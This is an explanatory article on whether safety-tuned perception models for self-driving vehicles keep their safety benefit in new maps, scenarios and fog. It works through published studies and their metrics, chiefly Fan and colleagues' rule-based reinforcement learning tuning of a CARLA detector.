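# Testing whether safety-tuned driving perception models stay safer in unseen scenarios and sensor conditions

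## What does it mean to tune a perception model for the safety of the whole vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle usually divides driving among several pieces of software. A perception model turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. A planner uses that list to choose the vehicle's path or speed, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. Engineers have mostly trained perception models separately from the rest of the vehicle and judged them by how many labelled objects they find and how precisely they locate them. Some research groups now hope to reduce crashes by further training a perception model with a signal that reflects how its errors affect the driving.

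Researchers do most of this work in simulators or on recordings from a handful of cities. A vehicle that leaves those conditions will encounter different roads and drivers and worse weather, and the safety benefit may grow, shrink or disappear there.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple version of the chain from detection to control in its simulator tests. At every time step, a detector draws boxes around the road users in the lidar data. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, estimates speeds, and passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. The planner uses the tracked objects to plan a series of waypoints, which the controller converts into steering and throttle commands.

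Suppose a vehicle with such a system travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian stands in its lane, 30 metres ahead. How hard the vehicle must brake depends on its speed v, the distance R and the delay t between sensing and braking:

required braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

This formula is the stationary-object case of a more general one in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026), which sets the delay at 0.3 seconds. If the perception model reports the pedestrian at 30 metres, the vehicle needs to brake at 1.9 m/s², which the paper classes as comfortable. If the model misses the pedestrian until 12 metres, the vehicle needs to brake at 5.6 m/s². At 8 metres it needs 10 m/s², about the most that a car can manage. At 6 metres the vehicle cannot stop in time and hits the pedestrian at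 about 23 km/h.

Only the perception model failed here. For 2.4 seconds the planner received a list with no pedestrian on it, so it planned to hold its speed, and the controller carried out the plan. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner could reliably avoid obstacles missing from its list only by driving with excessive caution everywhere.

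If the same model misses a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, the vehicle drives past it. The vehicle's own lane is clear, and the planner would have produced the same path if the model had detected the car.

### Why accuracy scores can misjudge safety

Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, falls by the same amount whichever object it misses. So does the usual headline score, mean average precision, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) and ignores where objects are relative to the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues scored the errors of three detection systems on two public driving datasets by the braking or steering they would demand, and found that 65% to 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Many of the remaining errors were also harmless, because their filter for possible collisions doesn't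 use a lane map. In one dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars that it marked as critical were off the vehicle's path. They therefore offer the scores as a way to find errors worth a closer look, not as a substitute for driving tests.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Liao and colleagues give the example of two predicted boxes around a truck ahead that overlap the true box equally. The box slightly too close to the vehicle leads to early braking. If the box is too far away, the planner treats road occupied by the truck as free. False alarms can also cause unnecessary braking. Kaul and colleagues describe a phantom detection that stayed on the object list for 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by about 26 km/h.

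Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, made an early proposal to score detectors by how much their errors affect driving. They trained a planner on recorded drives, ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and measured how far the two forecasts of the vehicle's future positions diverged. A perfect detector scores zero, and missing a car in a distant car park adds almost nothing to the score. In scenes chosen because this metric and the standard ones disagreed, people agreed with the new metric 79% of the time. This is evidence about human judgement, and the study did not count crashes.

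Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving system in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and compared each detector's scores with its collisions. Plain average precision did well, with a correlation of 0.903. Weighting objects by their closeness raised this to 0.955, while a score based on changes in the planner's output reached only 0.770. Liao and colleagues report a weaker correlation for plain accuracy in their own earlier simulations, 0.699, compared with 0.925 for a score they designed to penalise boxes that are too far away or too small.

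The two results can be reconciled. Schreier and colleagues compared eight different architectures, each at half and at full training, so their detectors probably differed a good deal in overall quality, and a generally better detector finds more pedestrians and more parked cars. Safety tuning can instead move errors from dangerous places to harmless ones while barely changing the total. Liao and colleagues added a safety term to the detection part of SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together. Its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but its collision rate on recorded data also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%, so choosing by the standard score would have favored the version with more collisions.

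### What the tuning changes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model that has already learned its task, often with a new training signal. In ordinary training the signal is a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's output and the labels. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, set out a general way to add safety to it:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × risk of this error in this situation

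The risk term estimates how bad the consequences of a perception error will be once the controller has acted on it, and λ sets how much weight that estimate gets. Their simplest example is a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. If the pendulum is tilted by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push in the right direction, while an estimate of zero produces no push. The ordinary loss treats these two errors equally, but the risk term penalizes the second more. Liao and colleagues use a simpler method that doesn't estimate what the controller will do. Their loss gives extra weight to the side of each object that faces the vehicle.

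The aim in either case is system-level safety, or how safely the whole vehicle drives, which researchers measure by collisions or rule violations. It depends on the perception model, planner and controller together. A different planner may depend on different details of the object list, a limit that Schreier and colleagues acknowledge for their own results, so crash rates can differ between vehicles that use the same tuned perception model. To attribute a change in crashes to perception, an experimenter has to swap the perception model and keep the planner and controller the same.

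The safety-tuned model should also be compared with a base model that gets the same amount of further training without the safety signal, since extra training alone may improve a detector. Liao and colleagues did this for two camera-based detectors. They trained each for 12 passes through the data, then for 6 more with either the original loss or the safety-weighted one.

### Open and closed loop

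In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded data, and its outputs are scored but don't affect that data. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark paper, distinguishes the two by the source of other road users' movements and of the vehicle's own view. In open loop, both come from the recording. In a typical closed loop, software controls the other road users and a simulator generates the view. Some tests are hybrids. In DriveE2E's own, the view responds to the vehicle, but the other road users replay their recorded paths and will not brake for it.

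An open-loop test doesn't show what would follow from missing the pedestrian, because the recording comes from a human driver who saw the pedestrian and slowed down. If a perception model misses the pedestrian at 30 metres, the next frame still comes from a car that is already braking. The test counts a miss, but the car is never 6 metres from the pedestrian at full speed. The first reason that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for disagreement between the two kinds of test is that open-loop tests score a model in situations an expert driver brought about, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that follow from its own choices. A second survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists accumulating errors, interaction with others and recovery from mistakes among what open-loop tests cannot measure.

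Open-loop tests remain in use because they are quick. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores and three days to drive it through their simulated routes. Open-loop results can also be informative, at least for planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods and finds a correlation of 0.90 between an overall open-loop score and the closed-loop driving score, although some methods rank differently on the two scores. The open-loop sub-score for collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success, partly because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, which offsets an over-cautious planner's open-loop gains. Eight methods is a small sample, and none of this shows that an open-loop gain from safety tuning will carry over to closed-loop driving.

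### Three kinds of new conditions

A scenario is a driving situation defined by the road, the traffic, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training conditions and its test conditions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) adds the condition that the inputs change but the right answers do not. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks in an image, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".

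One kind of shift comes from new places and objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and exported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The perception model may fail to recognise things that were rare in its training data.

New behaviour by other road users has a different effect. A pedestrian may look just like those in the training data but run out from between two parked cars. The perception model may report the pedestrian as quickly as before, yet a delay of a few frames that used to be harmless now leads to a crash. The shift changes how much harm errors cause, perhaps without changing how many there are, so a detection score may not reflect it. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of software that predicts the movements of traffic, withholds certain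 manoeuvres from training to test such shifts separately from changes of city, weather and time of day.

The third kind concerns sensor conditions, such as fog, noise, blur, missing lidar points or a failed camera. The data can get worse even when the street and everyone on it stay the same. Weather can fit more than one class. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies severe weather as part of the environment and reserves "sensor noise" for faults such as motion blur and bad exposure. For a perception model, it makes more sense to classify weather by its effect. Fog mainly degrades the data, whereas snow also changes how the road looks and how people drive on it.

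These distinctions matter because some shifts reduce performance much more than others. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) changed one factor at a time in closed-loop simulation. Going from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, reduced performance by about 31%. Replacing the cars on the road with animals reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. These percentages may not transfer to perception models, because the models tested go straight from images to steering without a separate perception model. Still, readers can't conclude much from a claim that a model was safe "in new conditions" unless they know which conditions were tested.

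### Safety gain and retained gain

Let F stand for a failure rate, such as the share of drives that end in a collision, or for a score of rule violations. In any one set of conditions:

safety gain = F(base model) − F(tuned model)

To see whether the gain lasts, one measures it in reference conditions, usually close to those of training, and again in new ones:

retained gain = safety gain in new conditions / safety gain in reference conditions

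A ratio of 1 means that the tuned model keeps its full safety gain, and 0 means that it keeps none. A negative ratio means that the tuned model is more dangerous than the model it is compared with. The ratio can exceed 1 if the gain grows. It is useless when the gain in the reference conditions is close to zero, because small chance differences then change it greatly.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure.

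| Conditions | Base model: collisions | Tuned model: collisions | Safety gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 50% |
| New | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 20% |

The retained gain is 2 / 2 = 1, because the tuning prevents 20 collisions per thousand drives in both settings. That is half of all collisions in the original setting but only a fifth in the new one, where the conditions added 60 collisions per thousand drives and the tuning stopped none of those additional collisions. To still prevent half, the tuned model would have to crash in only 5% of the new drives, for a retained gain of 2.5. The absolute gain measures how many crashes the tuning prevents, and the relative reduction is the better guide to whether the tuning still works on the errors that now cause crashes. A report that gives only one of these measures, without the underlying rates, can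 make the same result look like success or failure.

### A gain can last while the model gets worse

In the example the tuned model crashes four times as often in new conditions as in old ones. It is not robust, if robustness means that a model's own performance holds up when conditions change. It still beats the base model by as much as before. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

change in safety gain = rise in the base model's failures − rise in the tuned model's failures

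Both crash rates rose by six points, so the gain from tuning did not change. A robustness test measures only the tuned model's rise, so it can't show whether the gain persists. The gain can also disappear while the tuned model's crash rate stays the same. On a quiet rural road, for example, both models might crash in 2% of drives. The tuned model's rate would be the same as before, but tuning would give no benefit there.

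The same confusion has arisen in research on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses less accuracy, but the second is still more accurate. The paper therefore uses two measures. One is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The other is the treated model's accuracy on shifted data minus the untreated model's, which corresponds to the safety gain in new conditions. Training can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on the other. In a test on video frames, models trained to withstand deliberately altered images beat the prediction by 6.7 points on average, but among those built on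 one common architecture, accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than without the special training.

Measuring whether the safety gain from tuning persists in new conditions requires four numbers: the scores of the base model and the tuned model in both the original and the new conditions. The image benchmark *BREEDS* (2020) divides a model's accuracy on shifted data by its accuracy on the original data, which shows how much of its accuracy that model keeps but doesn't compare it with a base model. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) reports all four numbers for a detector tuned on driving rules. The tuned detector's rule violations rose in simulated fog, but the base model's rose far more.

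## Did a detector tuned on safety rules stay safer on a new map and in fog?

In a December 2024 study, Fan and colleagues at Iowa State University fine-tuned a camera-based object detector in the CARLA driving simulator. The detector supplied the object list for a simulated car, and each drive was scored against four safety rules. They tested it on a different map against a copy that had received the same amount of further training on detection alone. The rule-tuned detector's violation score was 28% lower than the copy's in clear weather and 73% lower in fog. The gap widened in fog because the copy's score more than quadrupled.

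### An earlier version on recorded street scenes

The idea goes back to a workshop paper by the same group. *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning* (Tan, Fan and colleagues, 2022) scored drives with a rulebook, a set of rules ranked by importance. Each rule takes the record of a whole drive, including the positions of everyone else on the road, and returns zero if the vehicle complied and larger numbers for worse violations. The top rule covered collisions with pedestrians, and its score was the number of pedestrians hit times the speed of impact. The next rule covered collisions with anything else, and the one after that required the vehicle to hold a steady speed within a certain range of an object.

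The detector, a small model called YOLOv5s, was first trained in the ordinary way on front-camera images from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. It was then trained further in a very simple simulation. The vehicle starts from rest in front of one recorded image, moves straight ahead, and can only speed up, hold its speed or brake. Lidar readings inside each detected box give the object's distance. The objects stand still and the image stays the same as the vehicle approaches. The simulation is therefore not a full closed loop, since the vehicle's actions change the distances but not the detector's input.

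Training on the rules alone lowered the violation score in 24 of 50 test scenes and raised it in none. Of the other 26 scenes, 15 had no violation to remove. Training on both the rules and the ordinary detection loss lowered the score in 19 scenes and raised it in 5. Both versions detected objects less accurately, with mean average precision falling from 57.4% to 51.1% with rules alone and to 53.3% with both signals.

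These results don't show what happens in new conditions, because the training and test scenes came from the same dataset. The comparison was also uneven, because the base model had only the ordinary training, while the tuned versions trained for longer and with fewer artificial alterations to the images. Part of the change may therefore have nothing to do with the rules.

The way Tan and colleagues adjusted the detector was also a technical obstacle. They passed a gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters) back from the rule scores through the simulation and the controller, which requires formulas whose output changes smoothly with their input. A choice between speeding up, holding and braking doesn't change smoothly, and they don't explain how they got a useful gradient through it. CARLA, which the group planned to use next, provides no such gradient. The 2024 study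 therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and adjusts itself according to a score for their consequences, without needing a formula for what happens in between.

### How the detector's boxes move the car

Fan and colleagues used Pix2Seq, a detector that outputs its detections as a sequence of symbols. Each object takes five symbols, four for the edges of its box and one for its type. The images are 384 by 384 pixels, so each edge has 384 possible values, and there are 80 object types. They first trained the model on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

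For each symbol, Pix2Seq computes the probability of every option. It would normally output the most probable one, but during the safety tuning Fan and colleagues drew symbols at random in proportion to their probabilities. The detector then works as a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here, the situation is the camera image and an action is a set of boxes.

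Each step of a drive lasts 0.1 seconds. The detector produces boxes from the colour image, a simulated depth camera adds distances, and the vehicle's radar presumably provides speeds. The controller turns these measurements into an acceleration, and CARLA moves the vehicle and surrounding traffic forward by one step. The rules then score the new situation using the true positions of all objects rather than the detected ones.

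The controller never steers. It looks only at objects ahead in the vehicle's own lane, and for a pedestrian at distance d it computes:

highest permitted speed = √(2 × comfortable braking rate × d)

This is the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within d without braking harder than is comfortable. The permitted speed is higher when the obstacle is a car ahead, since that car also needs some distance to stop. If the lane is empty, the vehicle accelerates towards the speed limit. The paper doesn't give its comfortable braking rate. At an assumed 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s starts braking about 12.5 metres from a standing pedestrian.

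### The four rules

At every time step, each rule gives a score, and the total for a drive is the sum over all steps.

| Rule | Score at each time step |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | The vehicle's speed squared while it touches an object in its lane, otherwise 0 |
| Obstacle clearance | Required distance minus actual distance, if the vehicle is too close |
| No unnecessary braking | The braking rate, if every object is well beyond the required distance |
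| Progress | The shortfall below a set fraction of the target acceleration, if the road ahead is clear |

Squared speed stands for the energy of the impact, a common measure of how severe injuries are likely to be. The required distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a conservative set of conditions for avoiding collisions. For a pedestrian it is the vehicle's own stopping distance:

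required distance = v² / (2 × comfortable braking rate)

For a car ahead, the rule subtracts that car's shortest possible stopping distance. Fan and colleagues simplify RSS by setting the vehicle's response time to zero. The formula in the previous section used a response time of 0.3 seconds, which adds 3 metres at 10 m/s.

If the vehicle is again travelling at 10 m/s and the detector misses the pedestrian until they are 8 metres away, the vehicle can still stop in time with comfortable braking set at 4 m/s² and maximum braking at 8 m/s². However, it is too close to the pedestrian for about a second, so the clearance rule adds a total of roughly 22 points. If the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s, the collision rule adds 36 points for each tenth of a second of contact.

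Because the controller uses the same formulas as the rules, Fan and colleagues can prove that a vehicle with perfect perception never violates the rules, provided that it starts without a violation and the objects in its lane stay the same. Any violation would then come from the detector. In real traffic, the objects in the lane change whenever a car cuts in or a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and they may change in the simulated traffic too. The study doesn't report a test drive with the true boxes in place of the detected ones, which would have shown how many points come from such events.

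The study also drops the ranking that makes a set of rules a rulebook. It adds the four scores together, although one is in squared speed, one in metres, one in m/s² and one has no unit. One metre of missing distance for a tenth of a second therefore counts the same as touching someone at 1 m/s for a tenth of a second, and hitting a pedestrian counts the same as hitting a car at the same speed. If the group had measured speed in km/h, the collision rule would have weighed 13 times as much. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the detector studies, later co-wrote a paper on rulebook theory. Iowa State University reports that the paper is about ranking and reconciling competing goals, and that it responds to a concern about blending them all into a single cost function. The detector's reward blends its goals in this way.

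### Reinforcement learning or weighted labels?

The reward for each box mixes two parts:

reward = β × perception reward + (1 − β) × rule reward

The perception reward is a fixed amount for a box that has the right label and overlaps the true box by enough. If the box is wrong, the program replaces it with the true box and gives the same reward. For the rule reward, the program replaces a wrong box only if it triggers a violation, and the reward is the sum of the violation scores from that moment to the end of the drive. A wrong box that triggers no violation stays as it is and gets a rule reward of zero.

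The training step then raises the probability of each remaining box in proportion to its reward. Suppose the detector puts the pedestrian's box too far left, outside the lane, and the vehicle ends up with 22 points of clearance violations. The program swaps in the correct box and makes its five symbols more probable, with a weight of 22. If the detector misplaces the box of a parked car in the next lane, the weight is zero, so nothing changes.

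In most reinforcement learning, a program would give the harmful box a penalty and let the detector find a better one by trial. It would not need to know the right answer. Here it always does, and the training minimises:

loss = − violation severity × log(probability of the correct box)

Without the severity term, this is the standard loss for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The rules-only method is therefore largely supervised learning weighted by violation severity, and training on the perception reward alone is close to ordinary supervised learning on simulated images. The rules-only method resembles the risk-weighted loss of Corso and colleagues, except that its severity comes from running the simulated drive, not from an estimate made beforehand.

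Reinforcement learning still lets the detector train on images from situations that its own mistakes led to, and lets the severity weights come from a simulator and controller that no gradient passes through. But the method needs true boxes, which limits where it can work. A simulator provides them automatically, while on a real road someone would have to label them.

The weights are also imprecise, because a box's reward adds up all later violations. A mistake nine seconds before a crash can therefore get at least as much weight as one just before it. The paper says that a box must "trigger" the violation but gives no test for this. It also describes corrections only for wrong boxes and doesn't explain what happens when the detector produces no box, as when it misses a pedestrian, which is the most obvious danger.

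Fan and colleagues trained one version of the detector with only the perception reward, one with only the rule reward, and one with the mixture. Each version trained for 20 epochs (rounds of training) of 5 drives, with 100 steps of 0.1 seconds per drive. This comes to about 17 minutes of simulated driving, all in clear weather, with traffic drawn from 35 types of vehicle and 50 types of pedestrian. The training loss fell to nearly zero after 10 epochs. This could partly be because few drives contained any danger to learn from, since a drive without violations adds nothing to the rule loss.

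The perception-only version is a good base model because it was trained on the same number of drives as the safety-tuned version, but without the safety signal. The 2022 comparison had no such model.

### Violations in clear weather and in fog

Fan and colleagues tested all three versions on another CARLA map with randomly chosen types of vehicles and pedestrians, at fog densities of 0 and 40 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100.

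| Rule | Clear: perception only | Clear: rules only | Clear: mixed | Fog: perception only | Fog: rules only | Fog: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 42.79 | 25.10 | 45.65 | 303.59 | 47.40 | 86.10 |
| Clearance | 56.84 | 51.36 | 54.15 | 171.37 | 81.35 | 73.07 |
| Unnecessary braking | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Progress | 4.01 | 0 | 2.48 | 1.94 | 0.62 | 4.26 |
| Total | 105.61 | 76.46 | 102.28 | 479.31 | 129.37 | 164.04 |

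In clear weather, the rules-only version has a safety gain of 29 points, or 28%. It is better on every rule, and since it also scores zero for unnecessary braking and progress, it didn't reduce collisions by driving slowly or braking needlessly. The mixed version's total is only 3% lower than the base model's, and its collision score is slightly worse, at 45.65 against 42.79. Adding the safety signal to ordinary training therefore brought no clear benefit in these conditions. The 2022 study also found the mixture weaker than rules alone.

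In fog, the rules-only version's safety gain rose to 350 points, a 73% reduction in violations, for a retained gain of about 12. Yet this version was itself less safe in fog, where its violations rose by 53 points, or 69%, and its collision score nearly doubled. The gain grew only because the base model's violations rose by 374 points. If those had also risen by 69%, the reduction would have stayed at 28%.

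The mixed version's safety gain rises from 3 points in clear weather to 315. Its retained gain of about 95 means little because the clear-weather gain was so close to zero.

The rules-only version would still have been the best choice of the three for a foggy road. It is unclear whether the safety signal caused the difference, and judging that depends partly on how many crashes the scores are based on.

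The collision rule accounts for 261 of the 374 points by which the base model got worse. If the base model's collision score in fog, about 304, is the total for a single drive, it could come from one time step of contact at 63 km/h or from half a second of pushing against another car at 28 km/h. Fan and colleagues don't give the number of test drives or say whether the scores are totals or averages over drives. If there were only a few drives, one bad crash could produce most of the 73%. They also report no spread between drives and no repeated training, so a reader can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. The section on choosing scenarios discusses how many drives such a comparison needs.

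### What happened to detection in thicker fog

Fan and colleagues also measured detection accuracy at four fog densities, up to 60. They measured it separately for the objects used to calculate the violation scores (those in the vehicle's lane and travelling in the same direction) and for all others.

| Fog density | Relevant objects: perception only | Relevant objects: rules only | Relevant objects: mixed | Other objects: perception only | Other objects: rules only | Other objects: mixed |
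|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In clear weather, the rules-only version shows the intended effect of safety tuning. It is much more accurate than the base model on objects that matter for braking and slightly less accurate on other objects.

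The tuned detector's accuracy on relevant objects falls from 0.84 to 0.28 as the fog thickens. Its lead over the base model grows from 0.30 in clear weather to 0.38 at density 40, then drops to 0.15 at density 60, half the lead in clear weather. The driving test in fog used density 40, where the lead was largest among the four densities, and there are no violation scores for density 60.

The results look even less favourable if one counts errors instead of successes. In clear weather, the rules-only version removes 65% of the base model's errors on relevant objects (16 errors per hundred objects instead of 46). It removes 51% at density 40 and only 17% at density 60. By this measure the benefit shrinks at each step, although it appears to grow between clear weather and density 40 in the violation scores.

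Some of the figures are hard to explain by the safety signal. In clear weather, the mixed version's accuracy on relevant objects is 0.78 and the base model's is 0.54, yet their violation totals are almost the same. Either accuracy on these objects matters less for driving than expected, or the violation scores are noisy. In light fog, the mixed version's accuracy on other objects rises from 0.68 to 0.73. Fog shouldn't help a camera, so differences of 0.05 are probably within the range of chance.

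The oddest result is the base model's accuracy on other objects in fog. At density 40 it is 0.05, compared with 0.60 for the mixed version. The rules leave these objects out, and both versions had a perception reward for detecting them, so the rules don't directly explain the twelvefold difference.

One possible explanation is that the base model became too specialised, because it learned from every box in 10,000 clear-weather frames from one simulator. The rules-only version changed only in response to wrong boxes that caused violations, so it may have kept more of what it had learned from COCO's varied photographs. If so, it did well in fog because it had changed less, and a gentler form of ordinary training might work as well. But the mixed version also learned from every box, and it held up better in fog than either of the others until density 60. Another possible explanation is that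 the base model's training run went badly. Training each version several times from different random starts would help show whether the difference was due to chance.

A score for the detector before any safety tuning would also help, but the tables don't include one. If the untuned Pix2Seq did as well in fog as the rules-only version, the rules-only tuning would have avoided the damage done by ordinary training without adding any robustness. The paper only shows the boxes from before and after training for one scene.

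### What the new map can't show

All the scores in the tables come from the new map, so a reader can compare the safety gain between clear weather and fog but not between maps. On the training map, the rules-only version's reduction in clear weather might have been 60%, in which case over half of it was lost on the new map, or it might have been 28% or less. The result shows that the detector had some advantage on a map it had not trained on, but not how that compares with its advantage on the training map.

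It's also unclear how different the new map was, because Fan and colleagues don't name either map. Switching CARLA maps changes the roads, buildings and backgrounds, but the test used the same kind of traffic, with other vehicles and pedestrians under the simulator's built-in autopilot. Object types were chosen at random for the test, and Fan and colleagues don't say that they held any back from training. A new map of this kind mostly tests whether the detector copes with new surroundings, and does little to test how it handles new behaviour, such as a driver running a red light.

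The rules themselves could cause problems in other scenarios. They cover only objects ahead in the vehicle's lane, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no weight until they step into the lane. In clear weather, the rules-only version was less accurate than the base model on objects the rules don't cover (0.58 against 0.66). This might never matter on a map with few crossings, but on a street where children run out between parked cars, a planner that slows down for people at the kerb would need those detections. The test could not reveal this problem because it used the same controller and the same four rules as the training.

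Repeating the experiment could fill most of these gaps, and tuning each version takes only 17 minutes of simulated driving. The new experiment would test the untuned detector and the three tuned ones on both maps at each fog density, repeating the training and the drives often enough to show how much the results vary. The paper doesn't link to its code, so another group would first have to rebuild the system and choose values for the settings it leaves out, including β and the braking rates.

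### Fog in the colour image only

In CARLA, fog density affects only the colour camera, according to the *Python API reference* for release 0.9.11 and the reference for an earlier release. Fan and colleagues don't state which release they used. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the depth camera reads distances directly from the depth buffer, the simulator's record of how far each pixel is from the camera. The simulated radar has settings for range, field of view and number of points, but none for weather or noise.

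If the test ran on a release that works this way, the fog made objects harder to detect but did not affect the measurements of distance and speed. A misplaced box could still pick up the wrong distance, for example from the road behind a pedestrian. But when the detector placed a box correctly, the controller received the object's distance almost to the millimetre, however thick the fog.

A real vehicle has no depth buffer, so it has to measure distance with sensors such as lidar. Fog weakens and scatters lidar's laser pulses. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) adds this effect to CARLA because simulation tests usually leave it out. Errors in distance would cause further violations, and better boxes in the colour image would prevent few of them. All three versions would probably have scored worse in such fog, and the rules-only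 version could have removed a smaller share of the violations.

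## How do other safety-tuning methods work, and how far have they been tested?

Fan and colleagues found the consequences of a wrong bounding box by letting the simulated drive continue. Two other methods provide a safety signal without any driving during training. Corso and colleagues calculate in advance how dangerous each error would be in each situation, while Liao and colleagues use only the geometry of the predicted and true boxes. Both groups report fewer collisions or planned collisions, but neither has measured the safety gain in both familiar and new conditions.

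### Calculating the risk of an error

Corso and colleagues tested their 2022 method mainly on a simulated aircraft that has to spot other planes with a camera. When the detector finds a plane, the aircraft queries that plane for the other information it needs, and a controller orders a climb, a descent or no change. The controller bases its orders on the state, a short list of facts about the encounter that includes the difference in altitude and the time left before the planes meet horizontally. Failing to detect a plane is the only perception error that adds to the risk of collision in this simulation.

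The harm from a missed detection depends on what happens next, including any later misses. Corso and colleagues therefore replace the detector with a simple error model that gives the probability of a miss in each state, fitted to an ordinary detector's results on 10,000 simulated images. They then work backwards, second by second, from the moment when the planes meet horizontally. They score that moment as 150 minus the difference in altitude in metres, with higher scores being worse, so two planes at the same height score 150 and planes 100 metres apart score 50. For each earlier state, they account for whether the detector misses the other plane, how the controller responds and what errors could follow. This gives the probability of each possible final score.

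risk of error e in state s = CVaR of the final cost, if e happens in s and later errors follow the error model

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a miss has ten equally likely outcomes, eight with a harm score of 0, one with 50 and one with 150. With α at 0, the risk is the ordinary average, 20. With α at 0.8, it is the average of the worst two, 100, and as α approaches 1 it becomes 150. Corso and colleagues use CVaR because the error model only approximates the errors of a detector they have yet to train. A higher α leaves a margin for the mismatch.

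### Using the risk to train a detector

The risk enters the loss as an extra term, as the first section described. A yes-or-no detection causes a technical problem, because a small change in the detector's confidence usually leaves the decision as it was and so gives no gradient. Corso and colleagues get around this by letting the risk vary smoothly with the confidence p that a plane is present:

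risk term = p × risk if detected + (1 − p) × risk if missed

Raising p lowers the loss in proportion to the difference between the two risks. If a miss is no worse than a detection, the term doesn't push p up or down, however dangerous the state is.

A similar difference decides which training images to collect:

weight of state s = highest risk of any error in s − risk of no error in s

Two planes at the same height and two seconds apart get a low weight because a climb at 8 m/s gains at most 16 metres in that time, so they come dangerously close whether or not the detector works. The highest weights go to states with just enough time left to avoid the other plane. On the road, the pedestrian in the first section's example would get little weight at 6 metres if the cost function counted only whether a collision happens, since the car can no longer stop. To build the training set, Corso and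 colleagues drew states at random and kept each with a probability that rose with its weight.

### Results for the pendulum and the aircraft

On the pendulum task, each run ended when the pendulum tilted more than 45 degrees or after 500 steps. With 10,000 training examples, the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492. With 50 examples, selecting them by weight raised it from 152 steps to the 500-step limit in all five trials.

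These are the best results from five settings of α. The other four settings of the weighting averaged between 273 and 438 steps, with standard errors of 59 to 102, so the perfect score depends partly on the choice of setting. All five still beat the baseline's average in both experiments. Performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the worst case is failure in almost every state, the training signal no longer rewards accuracy anywhere.

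For the aircraft, they trained a small detector in four ways, with three trials of each. They trained every version with 200 passes through 10,000 simulated images. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision (less than 50 metres apart vertically and 100 metres horizontally) if the aircraft did nothing.

| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Precision | Recall |
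|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-weighted images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The tuned detectors had about the same recall as the baseline on randomly placed planes but found more of the planes that mattered. Most of the gain came from the choice of images, and very little came from the loss function.

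All 1,000 encounters came from one model, in which both planes fly straight at a constant horizontal speed of 45 to 55 m/s and approach each other nearly head-on. The risk-weighted training images used the same ranges of speed and heading, the same airport and the same flight simulator, while the baseline's images showed planes in random positions and orientations. Part of the 33% may therefore come from training on images that resemble the test rather than from the risk weighting. This can't explain the risk term's slight benefit, because that version used the same images as the baseline.

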